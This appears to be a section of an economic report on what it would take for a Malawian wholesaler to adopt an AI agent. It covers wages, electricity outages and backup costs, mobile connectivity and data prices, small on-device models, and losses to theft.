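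Better-paid occupations generally scored higher, as the break-even formula predicts. Among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, the score was about 0.025 higher when pay was twice as high, which is nearly the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile scores for all occupations. The increase was smaller for jobs that require a high-school education or less. For jobs that require a master's degree or more, the score fell as pay rose.

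The reversal is a problem for any forecast based only on wages, because these workers' time is the most expensive. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may choose not to hand it over, but they can't tell from their data which is true. In the formula, this work would take a long time to check and its errors would be costly, which can outweigh a high wage. They also found that whether existing AI tools could do the work explained 44 percent of the differences between occupations, compared with 35 percent for pay and education together.

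These results provide little direct evidence of how a country's wages affect its use of agents, because they compare different American occupations rather than the same occupation at different wages. A programmer earns more than a roofer but also does work that suits an agent far better, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of wages from that of the type of work. The sample includes only files in English, and most of their writers were probably technically skilled early adopters. Publishing instructions also doesn't prove that anyone uses them regularly. The American wage relationship is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting the use of agents in Malawi.

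The ranking of tasks should transfer better. Clerks who plan production and track orders and materials ranked 13th, ahead of most engineers, and their work overlaps with what the wholesaler wants an agent to do. But their American employers mostly keep those records on computers, and pay the clerks enough that an occasional $20 mistake is small by comparison.

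## Electricity: access, outages and the cost of backup

An AI agent needs electricity at several points between the customer and the computer that runs the model, whereas a clerk with a stock book and a pen can work through a blackout. Forecasts often represent this need with a country's electrification rate, a single figure that doesn't separate whether a place has a connection, how often the supply fails, and what backup power costs. A shop in Lilongwe may have had a connection for decades and still be without power for part of most working days.

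### Who has a connection

In 2024, 15.6 percent of Malawians had access to electricity, up from 11.2 percent in 2019, according to SEforALL's *Tracking SDG7* (2026). Only South Sudan, at 5.4 percent, and Chad, at 13.4 percent, had lower rates. Access rose faster in some other low-income countries over the same five years, from 17.6 to 34 percent in Burkina Faso and from 9.8 to 20.1 percent in Burundi.

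A household counts as having access if it gets at least 3 watts for four hours a day, or 12 watt-hours. That is enough to charge a basic phone about three times, but not to fully charge a typical smartphone. Assuming the wholesaler's laptop, router and phones draw 60 watts in total, they would use 480 watt-hours over an eight-hour day, about 40 times the minimum. The access rate is therefore a poor guide to how many places could run an office or who could use an agent by phone. In Malawi, 59 percent of adults own a mobile phone, nearly four times the share of people with electricity.

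Location is a better guide to electricity access than the national average. In sub-Saharan Africa, 83 percent of people in towns have access, compared with 33 percent in the countryside. Most firms that might buy an agent are in towns, but some of their customers live in the countryside.

Through Mission 300, the largest current electrification programme, the World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million Africans by 2030. The programme has reached over 50 million people since July 2023, at nearly double the earlier pace, but SEforALL calculates that the pace must roughly triple again. Building lines isn't enough, because many households near a line can't afford the connection fee or the wiring (World Bank, 2026). Estimates of how many people lack electricity also differ. The International Energy Agency counts 730 million worldwide in 2024, according to Energize's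 *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*, while SEforALL counts 655 million, so forecasters should take any trend from a single series.

### How often the supply fails

Firms' own reports are the best comparable evidence on outages. The first three rows of the table come from World Bank surveys summarised in Solis's *Defying Outages* and cover only firms that had outages. The Malawian figures come from AFIDEP's *The Costs and Benefits of Reforming the Power Sector for Business Friendliness* (2021).

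| Place | Outages a month | Hours each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| South Asia | 12.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.6 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Malawi | 7.4 | 3.6 | 27 |

The length of power outages matters more than their frequency for an AI agent. A laptop battery can last through any of South Asia's short outages, but perhaps not through one in Malawi.

Some of these surveys are more than ten years old, and Malawi's supply in 2026 was probably much worse than its row suggests. In March, the distributor Escom published a week's schedule of cuts lasting three to eight hours (Energy News Africa, *ESCOM Announces One-Week Nationwide Power Rationing*, 2026). Even three hours a day would come to 90 hours a month. By August, supply fell nearly a fifth short of peak demand.

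One cause is that connection programmes have outpaced generation, according to allAfrica's *Blackouts, Broken Promises* (2026). If supply stays fixed, each new household on the grid adds to the rationing, so a country's access rate can rise while its existing firms lose power for more hours. In that case, electrification would make office software harder for those firms to use.

Relief from Malawi's power cuts has come slowly. A new grid battery shortened the cuts at the end of July (Mhone, 2026, *Escom reduces power rationing*), but a battery only moves electricity from one hour to another. On 8 August, engineers energised a power line from Mozambique and imported 5 megawatts to test the meters. Regular trade could not begin until the two countries agreed on a price (allAfrica, 2026, *Malawi's Power Lifeline to Mozambique Finally Switched On*). The energy minister expected blackouts to ease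 by December, but the head of the Consumers Association of Malawi doubted it (allAfrica, 2026, *Mathanga*). The supply deal was still pending on 20 October (Munthali, 2026, *Mozambique deal nears to ease blackouts*).

### Where an agent needs power

Suppose a shopkeeper in Malawi orders sugar from a wholesaler's AI agent by text message during an evening blackout. Her phone runs on its battery, and the phone mast runs on the tower operator's batteries or generator. The model runs in a data centre abroad, which the Malawian grid doesn't supply. If the wholesaler keeps its stock list online, the agent can check it, confirm the order and write the invoice while the wholesaler's office has no power.

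| Link in the chain | Agent reached by phone | Agent in a firm's software | Agent on local equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Phone battery | Laptop battery, for a few hours | Mains or the owner's backup |
| Phone mast | Tower operator's backup | Tower operator's backup | Often unnecessary |
| Office equipment | None, if records are online | Router and the devices staff use to record stock | The machine itself |
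| Data centre | Abroad | Abroad | None |

A model running on an on-site machine without backup stops when the building loses power. For example, if the office has power for 75 percent of working hours and the mobile mast for 95 percent, a machine without backup works 75 percent of the time and a phone-based agent 95 percent. Staff who need both the office supply and the mast can work 70 to 75 percent of the time, depending on how much their outages overlap. A laptop battery that lasts through every cut would bring them close to 95 percent.

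Power cuts disrupt the agent's records more easily than the agent itself. If the stock-keeper sells 20 bags of sugar over the counter during a cut and doesn't record the sale until morning, the agent may promise the same bags to another customer that evening. The owner could avoid this by having staff record sales on a phone.

Small solar kits can run phones and lamps but not the computers needed to run AI models locally, according to Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026). Local models usually need much more powerful computers than these kits can support. In good sun, a 50-watt panel can supply the roughly 190 watt-hours a day that an 8-watt router uses, although the article says small kits can't power routers continuously.

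### What outages do to firms

Comparing firms that have many outages with firms that have few can misstate the harm outages do. Fast-growing regions strain their grids, which would make outages look harmless. Badly governed regions may have poor power along with other problems that hurt firms, and the comparison would blame outages for all of the damage. Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2016), in *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?*, dealt with this by using changes in the availability of hydroelectric power in India, because a dry year reduces the electricity supply for reasons that have little to do with how well factories are doing. They estimated that the average level of shortages reduced the average plant's revenue by 5 to 10 percent.

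Productivity fell by much less, because factories could store most of their inputs, such as cloth, until the power came back. Much of an agent's work can also wait. A payment reminder, for example, can go out two hours late. In the researchers' simulations, reported by VoxEU, small plants lost two to three times as much of their variable profit as large plants, partly because smaller generators cost more per unit of electricity.

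Estimates for Africa vary widely. Solis reports that ending outages could raise labour productivity in Ghana's small and medium manufacturers by about 10 percent. The estimate comes from a survey of more than 800 firms from 2011 to 2015, a period that included several years of electricity rationing. Solis also cites Cole and colleagues (2018), who estimated that sales in 14 African countries would rise by 85 percent if outages fell to the South African level.

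Lost hours alone are unlikely to explain the 85 percent figure. It implies that firms sell 46 percent less than they could, but outages in the region average 14 hours a month, only about 7 percent of a 208-hour working month even if they all fall in working time. Damaged equipment and lost customers could add to the harm, but some of the estimate may reflect other problems in places with bad power. The Indian and Ghanaian results are safer to rely on.

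Generators only partly protect firms from outages. In *When the Lights Go Out*, a study of 63,200 manufacturers in 121 developing countries, Lashitew (2026) found that when outages worsened, firms with their own generators spent more on fuel and still lost revenue.

All of these estimates are for manufacturers, and none measures whether outages stop firms from adopting AI. Office work uses far less electricity than running a loom, so it should be easier to keep an agent running during an outage. But the estimates cover only existing firms, so they miss any that never opened because of shortages. Allcott and colleagues found suggestive evidence that factories in electricity-intensive industries were less likely to open where shortages worsened.

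### Why utilities fail

Only 40 percent of electricity utilities in low- and middle-income economies recover the cost of supply, according to Solis. In 2023 Malawi's regulator calculated that Escom needed an average of K157.50 per kilowatt-hour, Lester reports in *MERA nods to ESCOM’s proposed tariff increase*. The average price was then about K104, or two-thirds of the cost. The regulator approved increases over four years, but the one due in September 2025 came late, and Escom said the delay added to its difficulties, according to APA News.

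The average price has since reached K160.13, according to Nation Online's *Electricity tariffs go up 12%*. This probably doesn't recover full costs, although it appears to in kwacha, because spare parts are priced in dollars and the kwacha has lost value. In November 2023 Malawi devalued it from about 1,180 to 1,700 to the dollar. The price that the regulator thought adequate was worth about 13 US cents before the devaluation, and the current one is worth 9 at the official rate.

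Escom also reports losing 30 percent of generation to theft, according to the International Trade Administration's *Malawi Country Commercial Guide*, though that figure may include electricity lost as heat in the wires, which is hard to separate from theft. If a utility sells only 70 of every 100 units it generates, the price of each unit sold has to cover the cost of generating 1.43 units. Unpaid bills have the same effect. Raising prices to make up the difference charges paying customers for electricity that others used, and it increases the reward for stealing.

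A utility short of money can put off maintenance and new plants for years before customers notice. Politicians have little reason to object, because voters notice a low price or a new connection at once. Malawi's energy sector needed K468 billion in the 2025/26 fiscal year and the Treasury allotted K21 billion, according to a Japanese aid agency paper cited by allAfrica. In April 2026 the energy minister blamed the country's blackouts on the previous government's failure to maintain equipment, while the generating company blamed a shortage of foreign exchange (allAfrica's *Power Crisis Turns Political As Government Blames MCP*), and both explanations could easily be true.

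Outside money doesn't necessarily fix a power utility's problems. Escom's finances were already weak in 2011, when Malawi signed an agreement with the American aid agency MCC that brought about $350 million into the power sector by 2018. An independent evaluation cited by AFIDEP still found that poor governance and management were main causes of Escom's outages and weak finances.

Egypt did much better than Malawi after its own power crisis. It invested $17 billion, roughly eight times as much per person, and brought in private companies. The share of Egyptian firms with outages fell from 80 percent in 2013 to 35 percent in 2023, according to the Energy for Growth Hub. Egypt is far richer than Malawi, but its recovery shows that a forecast for the early 2040s shouldn't assume today's blackouts will last.

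### What backup would cost the wholesaler

The wholesaler's equipment uses about 12.5 kilowatt-hours a month if it runs eight hours a day for 26 days. *Malawi electricity prices* gives a business price of K293 per kilowatt-hour in March 2025. A later 12 percent increase raises that to about K328, so the electricity costs about K4,100 a month. That is about K14 for each of the 300 monthly tasks, or about 1 percent of the cost of an hour of a clerk's time.

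Now suppose that cuts take two of the eight working hours each day. The comparison below assumes:

- a $100 battery pack that lasts three years
- a $400 set of solar panels, battery and inverter that lasts five years
- a $200 petrol generator that lasts three years and burns 0.4 litres an hour

The firm buys the equipment at the black-market exchange rate of K5,000 to the dollar. Petrol costs K5,619 a litre, the September price reported in *Mera maintains petrol, diesel prices, raises kerosene* (Viano, 2026). Repairs and interest are extra.

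| Source of power | Kwacha a month | Kwacha per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, if it never failed | 4,100 | 14 |
| Grid with a battery pack | 18,000 | 60 |
| Solar with a battery, no grid | 33,300 | 111 |
| Grid with a petrol generator | 147,700 | 492 |
| Petrol generator alone | 495,300 | 1,651 |

Running a generator for an hour uses about K2,250 of petrol. In that hour the firm has about 1.4 tasks to do, which clerks could do on paper for K1,900, so it is not worth starting a generator just for the agent. If the generator is already running for the lights and the fridge, the agent adds almost nothing to the fuel cost. About half of firms in sub-Saharan Africa own or share a generator, according to Solis, but small firms are less likely to.

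Fuel for backup generators can also run out. By late October, Malawians had been queuing at filling stations for over a month (Mphiya, 2026, *Malawi has Africa’s highest fuel prices*). On 17 November, the government still had no date for new deliveries (Mann, 2026, *Malawi Gives No Date for New Fuel Deliveries*). Malawi imports both petrol and turbine parts, so a shortage of dollars can shut down the grid and backup generators at the same time.

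With solar, the owner doesn't have to queue for fuel, and Solis reports that the price of solar modules, the main component, fell by up to 93 percent between 2010 and 2020. But the owner has to pay in advance, and the assumed set costs K2 million, slightly more than a month's payroll. Borrowing the money for five years at an assumed 30 percent interest would raise the cost per task from K111 to about K216. Where the grid works for most of the day, a battery pack is the better purchase. An owner there who has a good laptop battery and a phone for the connection may not need even the battery pack.

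These power costs are small compared with the agent's subscription, which is K333 per task at the black-market rate, but they can still determine whether the agent or the clerks are cheaper when the totals are close. When each error cost K35,000, the agent cost $82 a month and the clerks $79. Grid power with a battery pack would add about $4 to the agent's cost, and grid power with a generator would add about $30.

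### When power rules adoption out

A lack of power rules out an agent when the work can't wait for the supply to return and backup costs more than the work is worth. A clinic that depends on an AI scanner may be in that position if it can't afford a large enough battery. An office far from the grid is in that position if its only option is petrol, which costs K1,651 a task, more than a clerk's hourly pay. Solar would cost the same office K111 a task, which makes the agent more expensive to use but doesn't rule it out. For agents reached by phone, power is rarely the deciding factor unless the mast fails or people have nowhere to charge.

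Solis reports that 72 percent of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have outages but only 39 percent call electricity a major obstacle. Some of the others have bought backup, some hardly use electricity, and some have worse problems. Complaints about electricity don't distinguish these cases well.

A better sign is whether similar businesses keep their electronic work going through a long power cut. If they do, they already have a way to power their devices, and an agent that runs on the same setup will carry an extra cost, but outages won't prevent its use. If they use computers when the power is on and return to paper when it fails, an agent that depends on the office having power will be unreliable for urgent work. If they don't use computers even when the power is on, better electricity alone probably won't change much. During the next scheduled cut, the wholesaler's owner could check whether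 the mobile-money outlets on the same street are still paying out.

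## Connections and devices

Using an AI agent on a phone requires a mobile signal, which most offline Africans already have. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, measures two gaps. The coverage gap is the share of people who live out of range of mobile broadband, meaning a 3G network or better. The usage gap is the share who live within range but don't use mobile internet.

The figures below, for sub-Saharan Africa, come from GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) and count only people who go online with their own device.

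| Share of population, % | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use mobile internet | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Usage gap | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Coverage gap | 16 | 13 | 10 |

In two years, the coverage gap shrank by 6 percentage points while the share of users rose by only 2, so the usage gap widened. Across Africa, the coverage gap fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 points, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. GSMA expects sub-Saharan Africa's usage gap to take more than 30 years to close, but it would take about 65 years if use keeps rising by one point a year.

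GSMA notes that the people still out of range live mostly in poor, thinly populated rural areas. This makes them expensive to reach and unlikely to be an agent's first customers. The usage gap matters more to a forecaster. GSMA reports that 68 percent of the people in it worldwide own no mobile phone. A better app won't help them unless they can borrow a phone, as many people do.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also counts people who go online with borrowed devices. It estimates that 76 percent of people worldwide use the internet (ITU, 2026). According to ITU figures reported by 王 (2026) in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, 93 percent of people are online in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, where 57 percent of people aged ten or over own a phone. With these rates of internet use, the share of the whole population using AI is just over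 100 times as high in rich countries as in poor ones. The earlier estimate of nearly 130 times assumed that only a quarter of people in low-income countries were online.

Network speed is a smaller problem, because an agent that exchanges text messages needs neither 4G nor 5G. In 2025, 4G reached 83 percent of Africans and 5G only 15 percent (Baburajan, 2026, *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*).

### What a phone and data cost

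The cheapest new phone that can go online cost a median of $54 across low- and middle-income countries in 2024, or 16 percent of average monthly income, according to GSMA. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is about 24 percent, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026). People tend to find a phone affordable when it costs 15 to 20 percent of monthly income.

For the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa, the same phone cost 87 percent of a month's income in 2024 and 76 percent at the end of 2025. That improvement has probably already disappeared. The AI boom is making AI cheaper, but its data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips, and therefore of the phones that poor people would use to reach AI. GSMA reports that memory prices more than doubled in the two quarters to early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent in the next quarter. That is at least a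 3.6-fold increase in nine months. The research firm Omdia expects Africa's smartphone market to shrink by 26 percent in 2026, according to O'Grady's *Why are smartphone sales declining in Africa?*

In Malawi, $54 is about K95,000 at the official exchange rate, a third of a clerk's monthly pay. At the black-market rate it is K270,000, almost a full month's pay. The wholesaler in Lilongwe already owns three smartphones, but its smaller customers may not own one.

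Phone companies are trying to spread or lower the cost of devices. Safaricom sold 2 million 4G phones in Kenya on daily payment plans, and smartphones rose from 44 to 50 percent of the connections on its network. In Ethiopia, Ethio Telecom sells 4G devices from about $17 that store users' files online, so the buyer saves on memory but depends more on the connection. GSMA reports both examples and a pilot of cheap smartphones in six countries, which do not include Malawi.

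Governments can lower phone prices by cutting taxes on them. South Africa removed a 9 percent duty on cheap smartphones in April 2025, and monthly sales of entry-level models rose from about 250,000 in March 2025 to 460,000 in February 2026, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge*. Removing the duty probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the duty was small and buyers who knew about the cut had a reason to wait in March. The GSMA also has an interest in lower phone taxes, since its members sell more data when phones are cheaper.

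Whether data is affordable depends on the measure. GSMA finds that in 2024, one gigabyte a month cost less than 2 percent of average income in the median country of sub-Saharan Africa. Mahler and colleagues at the World Bank find that five gigabytes cost more than 15 percent of the average person's budget in low-income countries. The larger bundle explains only part of the difference, since the median price across low- and middle-income countries is $3.70 for one gigabyte and $6.40 for five. GSMA also measures income as GDP per person, which includes company profits and government spending that households don't receive, and its median covers some much richer countries. The World Bank figure is the better guide for a shopkeeper in rural Malawi.

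People use less data because of these prices. A typical user in a high-income country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a low-income country, according to the ITU.

### Did fast internet create jobs?

The best-known evidence on how better connections affect African economies comes from *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019). Around 2010, new undersea cables from Europe reached one coastal country after another, and the extra capacity spread inland only along existing land cables. Hjort and Poulsen compared places on those land cables with places off them, before and after the sea cable arrived. They measured how much the difference between the two groups changed, so the comparison would not be biased simply because connected towns had always been richer.

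"The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa", which covers 12 countries, found that employment rose in places that got fast internet, by about 3 percent in South African data and by about 7 and 13 percent in two surveys covering several countries. Most of the increase was in skilled occupations. Less-educated workers also gained, though by less, and there was little sign that jobs had moved there from elsewhere. In the countries with data on firms, more firms opened, and productivity and exports increased.

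These effects are large, perhaps implausibly so. David Roodman re-examined the study in 2024 and found that most of the results didn't hold under reasonable changes to the method, such as locating the surveyed places differently. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected only if it was very close to a land cable, but most of their location data wasn't precise enough to establish that, so some places were probably in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect harder to detect, so they don't by themselves explain why the study found one. Still, results that depend on how a researcher locates the surveyed places are a weak basis for a forecast.

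Even if the original estimates are right, they describe places that moved from slow to fast internet when few people had any internet access. A text-based AI agent needs much less speed. The study is better evidence that firms can find uses for a good connection than that a faster one would lead to the adoption of AI agents in Lilongwe.

### Cable cuts, shutdowns and satellites

The models behind most AI agents run abroad, so an agent can become unreachable while local calls still work. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Ivory Coast disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries, and full repairs took weeks. That May, two cables off Africa's east coast failed at the same time. Tanzania was among the worst affected, and landlocked Malawi, which reaches the sea cables through its neighbours, also lost capacity. Most users got some service back within days as operators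 moved traffic to other routes, but the extra traffic slowed those routes.

Congestion of this kind slows agents that send screenshots far more than agents that send text. At 100 kilobits a second, a 5-kilobyte text message takes 0.4 seconds to send, and a half-megabyte screenshot takes 40 seconds. An agent that needs 40 screenshots to finish a task would spend about 27 minutes sending them.

Governments also switch the internet off, most often around elections. Tanzania did so for about five days starting with its October 2025 election, and Uganda for about four days around its January 2026 vote. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan for two days in the autumn of 2025. A wartime blackout in Ethiopia's Tigray region lasted about two years.

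Five days every five years is less than 0.3 percent of the time, far less than Malawi loses to power cuts, but the five days are consecutive. The wholesaler sells about K1.3 million of goods on an average working day, so a five-day shutdown could put more than K6 million of sales at risk if the owner has dismissed the clerks. The shutdown is only a nuisance if the clerks are still there and know how to take orders by phone and write them in a book.

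Satellite internet can bypass broken cables. Starlink, owned by SpaceX, has sold service in Malawi since 2023. At an assumed $40 a month, it would cost twice as much as the agent's subscription, not counting the dish, and both effectively have to be paid in dollars, which are scarce. Several shops could share one dish, so it is more plausible as a backup for a market than for a single wholesaler.

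Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones would do more for people out of range of a mast. In 2025 this service was still experimental and mostly limited to text messages, according to connectivity.technology's *The state of mobile internet coverage* (2025). In December 2025, Airtel Africa, one of Malawi's main operators, announced that it would introduce Starlink's version across its 14 markets from 2026, beginning with texts and data for selected apps. This could shrink the coverage gap quickly, but it would not change the much larger usage gap, since people would still have to own a phone. Satellite companies are also still subject to government control. Starlink disabled its terminals in Uganda, where it had no licence, shortly before the January 2026 election.

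### The wholesaler's data bill

An agent's data use depends mostly on whether it exchanges text, sound or pictures. The table assumes 300 tasks a month. It uses the GSMA's 2024 median prices for low- and middle-income countries, since comparable Malawian prices may differ. It converts them at the official exchange rate because phone companies charge in kwacha.

| What the agent exchanges | Assumed data per task | Data a month | Bundle needed | Cost a month |
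|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 messages of 5 kilobytes | 30 megabytes | 1 gigabyte, $3.70 | K6,500 |
| Live voice | 5 minutes at half a megabyte a minute | 750 megabytes | 1 gigabyte, $3.70 | K6,500 |
| Pictures of a screen | 40 pictures of half a megabyte | 6 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes, $11 | K19,300 |

Text takes up only 3 percent of the smallest data bundle, so a firm that already buys data would pay almost nothing extra. Even the pictures cost only 7 percent of a clerk's pay. An agent needs them when it operates a program the way a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. If that program runs on the office laptop, every picture has to travel from Lilongwe to the data centre. A seller who understood the market would instead run the program in a browser in the data centre, so that only text crosses the Malawian network.

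The firm's data costs are therefore unlikely to determine whether the agent is worth buying, but its customers' data costs might, because a shopkeeper who buys a few megabytes at a time may not want to use them to order sugar.

### Small AI

Another way to cope with a bad connection is to use tools that work offline. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) gives examples of small AI, including a phone app that identifies crop pests from a photograph and a handheld device that helps screen for tuberculosis. "Small AI" covers both tools that run entirely on the device and tools that merely use little data, and the two kinds need very different equipment.

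Whether a language model fits on a device depends mainly on memory. A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the space they occupy is:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, which halves or quarters the memory the model needs but reduces accuracy somewhat. The device also needs memory for its other programs and for the text the model is processing.

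| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion | 0.5 to 2 gigabytes | A fairly good smartphone |
| 8 to 30 billion | 4 to 15 gigabytes | A good laptop or a small office server |
| 70 to 120 billion | 35 to 60 gigabytes | An expensive server |
| 300 billion or more | 150 gigabytes or more | A data centre |

Few phones in poor countries meet even the requirements in the first row of the table. Among people in sub-Saharan Africa who use mobile internet on their own device, up to 60 percent use a basic phone or a 3G smartphone, according to GSMA. Rising memory prices make it less likely that their next phone will have enough memory for a model.

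Small models are adequate for a single, well-defined job, such as sorting messages into orders and complaints. They do worse on long tasks because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it completes a 20-step task 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the completion rate falls to 36 percent. A small model can therefore seem nearly as good as a larger one in conversation but fail most long tasks.

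The gap closes with time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on one gaming graphics card lagged the best models by about a year or less. But a card that draws 300 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, five times the earlier estimate for all the wholesaler's office equipment, and the owner would have to buy and guard it. The wholesaler would also still need the phone network, because the agent's job is to exchange messages with customers. A local model is more useful to a farmer with a diseased plant, since the phone can examine the photograph and give an answer offline.

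### Trials of tools that work by message or call

Rori, the mathematics tutor in Ghana, is the best-tested example of AI over a weak connection. Its model runs in a data centre and pupils see only short WhatsApp messages, so they need only a cheap phone and some data. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested it with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. In some schools, pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, on top of their usual lessons. Their scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of pupils in the other schools, a large effect for such a cheap programme.

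The trial covered only eleven schools, so one unusually good head teacher could have changed the result. The pupils with Rori also spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, and the trial doesn't show how much they would have learned from the same hour with a textbook. Their schools set aside the time and the phones, so a trial in which families had to find both would be better evidence about adoption.

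A trial without AI suggests that the communication channel matters too. When Botswana's schools closed during the pandemic, Noam Angrist, Peter Bergman and Moitshepi Matsheng (2022) sent some families weekly text messages with arithmetic problems and gave others the same messages plus a short phone call from a teacher. The calls and messages together raised pupils' scores by 0.12 standard deviations, while messages alone had no clear effect. An AI voice could make such calls for much less than a teacher, but children might not give it the same attention.

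In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International offers farmers a chatbot called Ulangizi, which answers questions in Chichewa. Many farmers have no smartphone, so a local adviser carries one from farm to farm, asks their questions and plays the answers aloud. One phone can therefore serve a whole village, and farmers have someone they know to hold accountable if the advice is bad. Paying for the adviser's time costs less in Malawi than buying a phone for every household.

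### What still works on a poor connection

An agent can do a task over a poor connection if the task needs little data, can wait, and leaves the records in order if it stops halfway. The wholesaler's tasks meet these conditions roughly as follows.

| Task | Slow connection | Offline for an hour | Offline for five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reminders | Works | Messages go out late | Clerks ring the largest debtors |
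| Orders by text | Works | Shopkeepers wait or ring the office | Clerks take orders by phone |
| Orders by voice | Calls break up | Clerks take over | Clerks take over |
| Stock records | Work if staff can save entries on a phone | The agent's count goes out of date | Staff return to paper and recount afterwards |
| Operating a program on the office laptop | Very slow | Stops, perhaps with a form half finished | Stops |

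The case in the last row is the most dangerous. If the connection drops after the agent submits an order to a supplier but before it receives the confirmation, it may order the same truckload twice. Banks prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique number, so that their systems can reject a repeat. The owner should ask whether the agent's seller does the same for orders.

Distance from the data centre matters much less than these details. M-Pesa's servers were in Germany until 2015, and Kenyans sent each other billions of dollars through them. Each transfer needed only a few short messages, and the system could check whether it had gone through.

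For this firm, a poor connection limits what the agent can do more than it prevents adoption. The customers' lack of internet access is a larger limit. Nearly three times as many Malawian adults own a mobile phone as use the internet, so an agent that accepts ordinary text messages could reach far more people than one that needs an app. The firm's customers are shopkeepers, who are probably better connected than the average adult. The owner could check in an afternoon by marking which customers in the credit ledger have WhatsApp.

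## Theft and fraud

The batteries that keep phone masts running during blackouts are valuable to thieves, as are firms' laptops, routers and solar panels. Theft makes equipment more expensive to own and shared networks less reliable. When an AI agent handles money, criminals may also target the account it uses.

### How theft taxes equipment

An owner who expects theft pays for it every year, even in years when no thief comes. The yearly cost is roughly:

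theft cost = q × L + P

Here q is the chance that someone steals the equipment in a given year, L is the loss from a theft, and P is yearly spending on locks, guards and alarms. An insured owner pays a premium instead of bearing most of the expected loss, q × L, but the premium is usually higher than the expected loss because it also covers the insurer's costs.

Suppose a firm buys a $1,000 machine, such as a small server that runs a model on the premises. The machine lasts five years and saves $500 a year after power and repairs. Wear costs $200 a year, and interest at 30 percent on an average value of $500 costs $150, so the firm gains $150 a year if nobody steals the machine. A theft costs $600, with $500 for the machine's average remaining value and $100 for disrupted work. A steel cage and good locks cost $50 a year and cut the chance of theft by three-quarters. All these figures are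 assumptions.

| Yearly chance of theft without locks | Yearly gain without locks | Yearly gain with locks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144 | $99 |
| 5% | $120 | $93 |
| 10% | $90 | $85 |
| 20% | $30 | $70 |
| 50% | −$150 | $25 |

Locks are worth buying once the chance of theft is above about 11 percent. With locks, the machine is worth owning even when that chance is 50 percent, but theft and protection then use up five-sixths of the gain.

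Household surveys give a rough idea of plausible theft rates. In an older Gallup poll of 134 countries, about 14 percent of adults said someone had stolen from their household in the past year, according to Business Insider's *11 Countries Where Stuff Keeps Getting Stolen*. The share was 1 percent in Tajikistan and 50 percent in Sierra Leone. Those answers cover everything a household owns, so the risk to any one machine is probably lower.

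A guard is harder to justify than a lock for a single machine. At Malawi's minimum wage for small firms, a guard costs K1.58 million a year, or $315 at the black-market exchange rate, which is twice the total gain from the machine. The wholesaler in Lilongwe already pays people to guard its stock, so keeping a machine in the same building would add little to that cost. A household shop with nothing else worth guarding would have to pay the full cost.

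Using an agent by phone gives thieves almost nothing extra to steal. If the chance of losing a $54 phone were 20 percent a year, the expected annual loss would be at most $11, and a firm that already owned the phone would face that loss even without the agent. If the records are online, the owner can log in from another phone and keep working.

### What firms lose and what they spend

*Predation, protection, and productivity* (Besley and Mueller, 2017) uses World Bank Enterprise Survey data from more than 155,000 firms in 144 countries. On average, firms lost 0.8 percent of sales to theft, robbery, vandalism and arson, and spent 1.7 percent on security. Sixty-two percent paid for security, but only 20 percent reported a loss, which implies that the firms reporting losses lost about 4 percent of sales on average.

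If the wholesaler matched these averages, it would lose K3.2 million a year and spend K6.8 million on security. The two together would equal five months of payroll, or about eight times the yearly cost of the agent's subscription at the black-market rate.

Security also reduces an economy's output, because people who guard goods could be producing them instead. Besley and Mueller estimated this loss with a model in which each firm divides its workers between production and protection. Compared with South Korea, their low-crime benchmark, the average country lost about 2.6 percent of its formal firms' output. About two-thirds of the loss came from moving workers into protection. The estimate doubles to 5.2 percent if managers also put in less effort when they expect thieves to take some of the results. Firms with heavier losses also invested less, and this effect matters most for new technology.

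Firms hit by theft can lose much more than 4 percent of their sales. Losses among such firms averaged 9.5 percent of sales in Chad in 2018, according to IndexMundi's *Chad*, which reproduces World Bank data. IndexMundi's *Mali* gives 4 percent for 2016, and IndexMundi's *Togo* gives 7.3 percent for the same year, down from 12.7 percent in 2009. Such swings may be partly chance, since each average covers only the few firms in the survey that had a loss.

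The smallest firms, which the Enterprise Surveys leave out, often can't afford protection. The World Bank's *Safety First* (2023) reports that one formal firm in eight in South Africa loses money to crime each year, with losses averaging 11 percent of sales. It also cites a 2008 estimate that crime cost informal microbusinesses 20 percent of their revenue, although only about 1 percent of them spent anything on security. There is even less evidence from rural areas, mostly for lack of data, according to *Evidence and determinants of rural crime victimization in Tanzania* (Grote et al.).

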